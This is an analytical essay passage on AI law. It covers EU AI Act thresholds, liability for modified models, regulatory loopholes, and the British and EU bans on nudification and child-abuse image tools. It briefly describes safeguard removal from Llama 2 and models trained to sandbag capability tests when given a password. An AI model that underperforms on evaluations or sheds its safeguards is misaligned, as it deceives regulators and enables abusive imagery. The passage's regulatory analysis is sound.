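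Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models.

A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", including open-source ones. Their providers must also notify the Commission, test the models for misuse and unexpected behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for the American threshold,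 that much training costs about $14 million.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't belong in the tier despite its size, and officials can use benchmarks and other tools to place a smaller model there. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation, which Parliament or the Council may block.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition without losing any capability. Suppose a 2026 model can help someone plan a dangerous cyberattack. By 2028 it may be far behind the best models and no longer meet the definition, but it would be just as useful to an attacker unless defences had improved. The fixed compute threshold partly makes up for this, because the law will still presume that the old model qualifies.

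All of these duties stay the same even if the chatbot company's terms ban using the chatbot for hiring decisions. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both the model and the chatbot when the same company makes both. National authorities would supervise the retailer.

### Who answers for a modified product

A deployer can also become the provider of a system that was high-risk from the start by making a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original provider did not foresee in the conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. CERRE gives the example of a shop that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds software that analyses videos of candidates. Those changes would probably make the shop the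 provider of a new system, which would need a new assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The shop might extend the system to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's own settings to change the scoring and the shortlist cut-off. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Each change could alter who gets an interview, and its classification depends partly on what the vendor foresaw in its first assessment. Vendors can therefore reduce later disputes by assessing a wide range of settings at the outset. A good conformity assessment would have recorded what the maker expected the buyer to do, which the court in *Lachman* had to infer from a switch and three idle controllers.

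CERRE also describes a hospital where one vendor updates a program that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's alarm system uses those scores to set how closely it monitors each patient. The update may improve the scoring program but make the alarm system less reliable, even though the alarm system is unchanged and neither vendor has made a substantial modification. CERRE suggests periodically checking the combined effect of many small updates.

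Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's general-purpose model. Under the separate rule for models in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of the resulting model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' working measure of this is whether the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, which would cost roughly $4.6 million on the same assumptions as before.

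Few companies that fine-tune a model will use that much compute. The researchers who removed most of Llama 2's refusals for less than $200 used far less than a third of its training compute. Officials could still argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, but the one-third threshold wouldn't identify such cases. In the earlier example from California, company A trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B added 2 × 10^25. B's addition is only 22% of the original compute, so B would probably escape the European duties too, but A would not, because its model is well above 10^25.

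A company that modifies a model only for its own internal work generally has no model-provider duties either, though CERRE cautions that this exemption is uncertain. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, work that affects people's rights, or processes that are essential to a service for customers. A back-office tool can gradually become essential to such a service without anyone planning it.

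### Ways around the Act

Yew and colleagues catalogue what they call "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To qualify, a tactic must comply with the AI Act's wording, defeat its aims and save the company money. Because the Act was new, they had little evidence of companies responding to it this way and drew many of their examples from other fields.

A provider could present a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, and so reach the same classrooms under the lighter rules for models. The 2026 draft guidelines address this well because they treat a broadly marketed system as intended for the high-risk uses its provider doesn't exclude.

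The opposite tactic, which is harder to stop, is to define the purpose very narrowly and leave customers to take on the duties when they go beyond it. A chatbot company that expects employers to rank applicants with its product could forbid this use in every document and still collect their subscription fees. The draft guidelines would cover the company if its sales staff encouraged the use, but this is less clear if the staff said nothing about it. Regulators would do better to look at how many customers use the chatbot for hiring and whether the company ever enforces its ban.

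Yew and colleagues also suggest that a company might add a person to the process, then claim that the software only gives advice. That argument looks weak because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. A customer might also adapt a high-risk system with written prompts rather than fine-tuning, hoping that regulators will see prompting as a less substantial change. But the legal test is whether the system's compliance or purpose has changed, and CERRE lists revised prompts that unlock new abilities among the changes that may matter.

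For models, the obvious tactic is to keep training below 10^25 operations, perhaps by distilling a small model from a large one or by spreading the training over many devices so that the total is hard to measure. Companies could also choose benchmarks on which their models do badly, or train a model to underperform on tests. Yew and colleagues cite research in which giving language models a password changed their test performance. Officials can still assess a small model's capabilities directly, but they need tests that the developer hasn't chosen.

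The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this to the research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. A company could label commercial work as research and later use the results in its products.

They recommend clearer technical standards and independent assessments. They acknowledge that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and that court rulings might make some of these tactics implausible. They also acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation.

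The 2026 amendments also confirmed that if a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most AI products change often, so many will lose this protection quickly. But a vendor may put off a redesign that would make its system fairer, because it would then have to meet all the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the Act sets no such deadline for systems sold only to private employers.

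## Laws against AI tools that make abusive sexual images

Nudification tools are AI programs that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. In 2026 Britain and the European Union both banned them, and Britain also created an offence aimed at tools for making sexual abuse images of children. These laws resemble American paraphernalia law more closely than other AI rules do, because they restrict a product based on its intended use. They also face the problem that general stores pose for paraphernalia law, but on a larger scale, because an ordinary image model may be able to make the same pictures as a specialised app.

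The episode that drew the most attention involved Grok, the general chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature. Within days, users were making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls without their consent, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Regulators said some of the images amounted to child sexual abuse material. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images with the tool between 5 and 6 January. A law applying only to products sold for undressing people would probably not have covered Grok, because a picture editor has many harmless uses.

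### "Made or adapted" for child abuse images

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for producing child sexual abuse images or helping to produce them. It will also be a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a website, a model's weights or a small file that alters a model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it is also guilty.

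Scotland and Northern Ireland have parallel offences, but Scotland's covers only tools for making indecent photographs of children or realistic imitations of such photographs. The other two offences also cover tools for making some drawings and other non-photographic images.

This is a design-intent test. A general image model that could produce such images is not a generator under the Act unless someone made or adapted it for that purpose. The Act doesn't specify whose purpose counts or how a court should establish it, just as Congress didn't explain "primarily intended" in the paraphernalia statute. The Act is most naturally read to mean the purpose of whoever made or adapted the tool. Prosecutors could look for evidence of that purpose in the training data, the description posted with a file, or messages between the people who worked on the tool.

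The rules on knowledge are clearer for people who only possess a generator or pass it on. They have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. This puts the burden of proof on the defendant, unlike American paraphernalia law, which requires prosecutors to prove that the seller knew the goods' likely use. People who make or adapt a generator can't use the defence, presumably because they would almost certainly know what they had built.

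A person who was sent a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, people investigating crime, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, when it does online safety work. The operator of a website that stores users' files is not guilty if it did not know that one of them was a generator and removed it promptly after finding out.

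As of August 2026, none of the three offences was in force. Older laws already prohibit making or possessing indecent images of children, so the images remain illegal despite the delay. But prosecutors could not yet use the new offence against someone who had built or shared a tool without making any images.

### Permission to test

A developer that tests whether its model can produce illegal images of children may commit a crime if the model produces one. The Act therefore lets ministers create defences for testers they authorise. Authorised work can include investigating a tool's purpose (whether someone made or adapted it for prohibited material) and testing its capability (whether it "may be used" to create such material). Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs.

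This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise a particular tester. It is still an important addition to a law based on purpose, because a developer can't establish whether its safeguards work without trying to get past them.

The defences can cover the child abuse image-generator offences, the making of indecent images of children, and the creation of fake intimate images of adults. They can't yet cover the offence of making or supplying a nudification tool, though ministers could add it. This omission matters little to testers who only try out somebody else's product. A tester who altered a model to see how easily its safeguards could be removed would have more reason to worry, and would have to argue that no reasonable person would think the altered version was meant for making nude images.

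### Britain's ban on nudification tools

The nudification offence, in another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. It covers making or adapting a tool as a "generator of purported intimate images", or supplying or offering to supply one. Holder, a solicitor at the law firm KANGS, explains that such an image appears to be a photograph or film of a person, appears to show an adult, and shows them in an intimate state. The maximum sentence is three years.

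This time Parliament wrote an objective test of intent into the statute. A person is treated as supplying a tool for the banned use if a reasonable person would think so after considering all the circumstances. An app maker therefore gains little by saying that its product is for artists if the advertisements, sample pictures and menus suggest otherwise.

Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explained on the government's behalf that the offence would cover all intimate image generators, even those used to make consensual images. Defendants would have a defence if they proved that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images without the depicted person's consent. A company that makes sexual images of consenting adults would therefore be within the offence unless it proved that its precautions were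 good enough.

The Act does not list those steps. A checkbox saying "I have permission" seems unlikely to be enough, because an abuser can easily tick it. Checking the identity and consent of the person in the photograph would be much stronger evidence, but it would require the company to keep sensitive records.

Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence under this part of the Act, unlike possessing a child abuse image-generator under the other part. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the ban was aimed at the people and companies that design, supply and profit from the tools. Their customers can be charged with separate offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to create one, which have been in force since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

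The ban also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad. A foreign company with no staff or property in Britain would be much harder to prosecute, however the offence is worded.

### How the EU ban took shape

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification tools. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council added a ban in March 2026 covering "nudifier apps" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament drafted its own ban at the same time, focused on intimate images made without consent.

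Parliament's draft would not have applied to systems with effective safety measures that prevented users from creating the images, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council's draft was also limited to systems without adequate safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Wording of this kind covers Grok more easily than a purpose test does, but the seller of an app built for undressing people could argue that its filters are adequate.

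The provisional agreement in May made purpose a separate ground for a ban. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes a ban on releasing systems for the purpose of creating abusive sexual images, or without reasonable measures to prevent them. It also describes a rule for businesses that use such systems. Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

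EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the ban and used the wrong process, because the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The ban did take effect quickly, less than a year after xAI released the Grok feature. Because legislators moved so fast, they left several important phrases undefined, although Cuatrecasas notes that the final text describes the triggers in more detail than either draft.

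### What triggers the EU ban

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent, and also child sexual abuse material. Under the final text from the European Parliament and Council, a provider may not release a system if either of two descriptions fits it:

- making this material is the system's intended purpose
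- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report

The first description is a design-intent test. The second combines a capability test with a duty to take precautions, so a capable system is lawful if its provider takes adequate ones. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

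The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate under the preamble if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. If a system is intended to make intimate images of consenting people, its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

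For deployers, the rule depends only on purpose. A deployer breaks it by using a system in order to make the banned material, even if the system is lawful and the deployer had to get round its safeguards. Using a badly protected system for something else does not break the rule, and neither does producing such an image by accident. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people acting for personal, non-professional reasons, so it is national criminal law that applies to a man who makes fake nudes of a neighbour at home.

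The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, clothes try-on apps that expose no intimate parts, or edits that only change the background or brightness of an existing picture. Doctors may sometimes use realistic nude images of a patient who can't consent, for instance in an emergency. The preamble also describes legitimate compliance testing as a possible exception to the ban on child abuse material, where national law permits it.

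The EU's ban on AI nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Enforcement will be uneven at first. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework, The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

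### Three products under three laws

The table shows who would probably be liable for each of three hypothetical products, assuming the British offence on child abuse image generators is in force.

| Product | British offence: child abuse image-generators | British offence: nudification tools | EU ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An app advertised for undressing photographs | Nobody, unless someone made or adapted it for images of children | Its maker and suppliers | Its provider |
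| A general image model with effective safeguards | Nobody | Probably nobody | Only a deployer who uses it to make the banned material |
| An open model that a third party has adapted to make the banned images | The adapter, and anyone who holds or supplies the adapted version without a defence | The adapter and suppliers, if the images are of adults | The adapter, if it releases the new version, and possibly the original developer |

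The app's advertising is the best evidence against its maker. If the maker responded to the bans by renaming the app "Photo Retouch" and deleting the advertisements, a British jury could still consider its features, its training data and what customers mostly pay for. EU officials would find the purpose trigger harder to use, because under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider says about its product. But they could still use the safeguards trigger, since the renamed app produces the images on request and does nothing to prevent them.

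For the general model, the useful evidence is a record of what happens when people try to misuse it, including test results, logs of blocked requests and how quickly the company acted on complaints. Grok shows how such a case might go, although neither ban applied in January 2026. AI Forensics' estimate of thousands of images would be good evidence that people could reproduce the outcome without technical changes, and under the EU rule the dispute would then be about xAI's safeguards. A British prosecutor would first have to persuade a jury that a reasonable person would think xAI supplied the feature for making intimate images. That would be difficult on the day of release, but it would get easier the longer a company kept such a feature running unchanged after learning what people did with it.

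With the open model, investigators can compare the original with the adapted version. If the original can't make the images and the adapted version makes them readily, the change is evidence of the adapter's purpose, and so is the data used to produce it. Finding the adapter may be harder than proving the purpose, because people can publish files under false names. A site that hosts the file becomes liable in Britain only if it learns what the file is and fails to remove it promptly. A separate offence in the 2026 Act, also not in force by August, carries up to ten years in prison for running a site with the intention of helping people abuse children.

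The original developer's position is the least certain. Britain's reasonable-person test would usually protect a company that published a general model in good faith. In the EU, the answer depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Removing Llama 2's refusals, for example, was cheap but still required further training. If officials treat that kind of change as significant, the developer of an open model has to guard only against misuse of the unmodified model. If they don't, few open models that can draw realistic nudes could comply, because safeguards that users can cheaply remove are hard to call reliable.

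The preamble partly addresses this difficulty by tying the assessment of corrective measures to how a provider released its system, including as open source. A developer that publishes only weights might also argue that the ban doesn't apply because it covers "AI systems" and the developer has released only a model. The mention of open-source releases suggests that legislators meant the ban to cover at least some of them, but it doesn't settle whether weights alone count as an AI system.

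### Purpose, capability and precautions

The harm from abusive images depends on their number, but a test based on purpose or likely use measures their share of a tool's output. Suppose a nudification app makes 1,000 images a day, 950 of them abusive, while a general image service makes 10 million, one in a thousand of them abusive. The general service produces 10,000 abusive images a day, more than ten times as many as the app. Yet its likely use is harmless, and its developer can truthfully say it was built for other things.

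A test based only on capability would cover the general service and almost every other model that can draw realistic people. Companies would have to withdraw products whose users overwhelmingly make advertisements, illustrations and holiday pictures, or remove so much from the models that they could no longer help with anatomy or figure drawing. The British ban, which the government described as covering "AI models" and "bots" as well as apps, could have had some of this effect without the reasonable-person test and the defence for reasonable steps.

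A duty to take precautions avoids both results. If the general service had filters that stopped 99% of the abusive images, it would produce 100 a day instead of 10,000, and almost none of its other users would notice. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, interprets the EU ban as extending to general-purpose systems in this way and advises their providers to work on training-data filters and on classifiers that check requests and outputs.

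The duty is hard to apply. The EU article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" abuse, and a hundred victims a day is a lot by that standard. Safeguards that allowed that many might still satisfy the preamble if no competitor's filters did better. Stricter filters would also block more lawful pictures, such as medical drawings and artistic nudes. Officials will need agreed tests to decide such cases. Tests involving images of children depend on legal permission of a kind that Britain has only begun to create.

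The two bans also differ in who must prove whether the safeguards were adequate. In Britain, a defendant that supplied a tool for the banned use must prove that it took all reasonable steps. In the EU, a system that was not intended to make the material is banned only if it lacks adequate safeguards, so officials would ordinarily have to prove that they were inadequate. The British approach is appropriate for a business that chose to sell intimate images, while the European one is fairer to a provider of general-purpose systems, which may have built its safeguards carefully and still find that some users got past them.

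Neither approach does much about a capable open model that is already on thousands of private computers. Its developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch. For those copies, the law has to rely on prosecuting people who adapt the model, share the adapted version or make the images.
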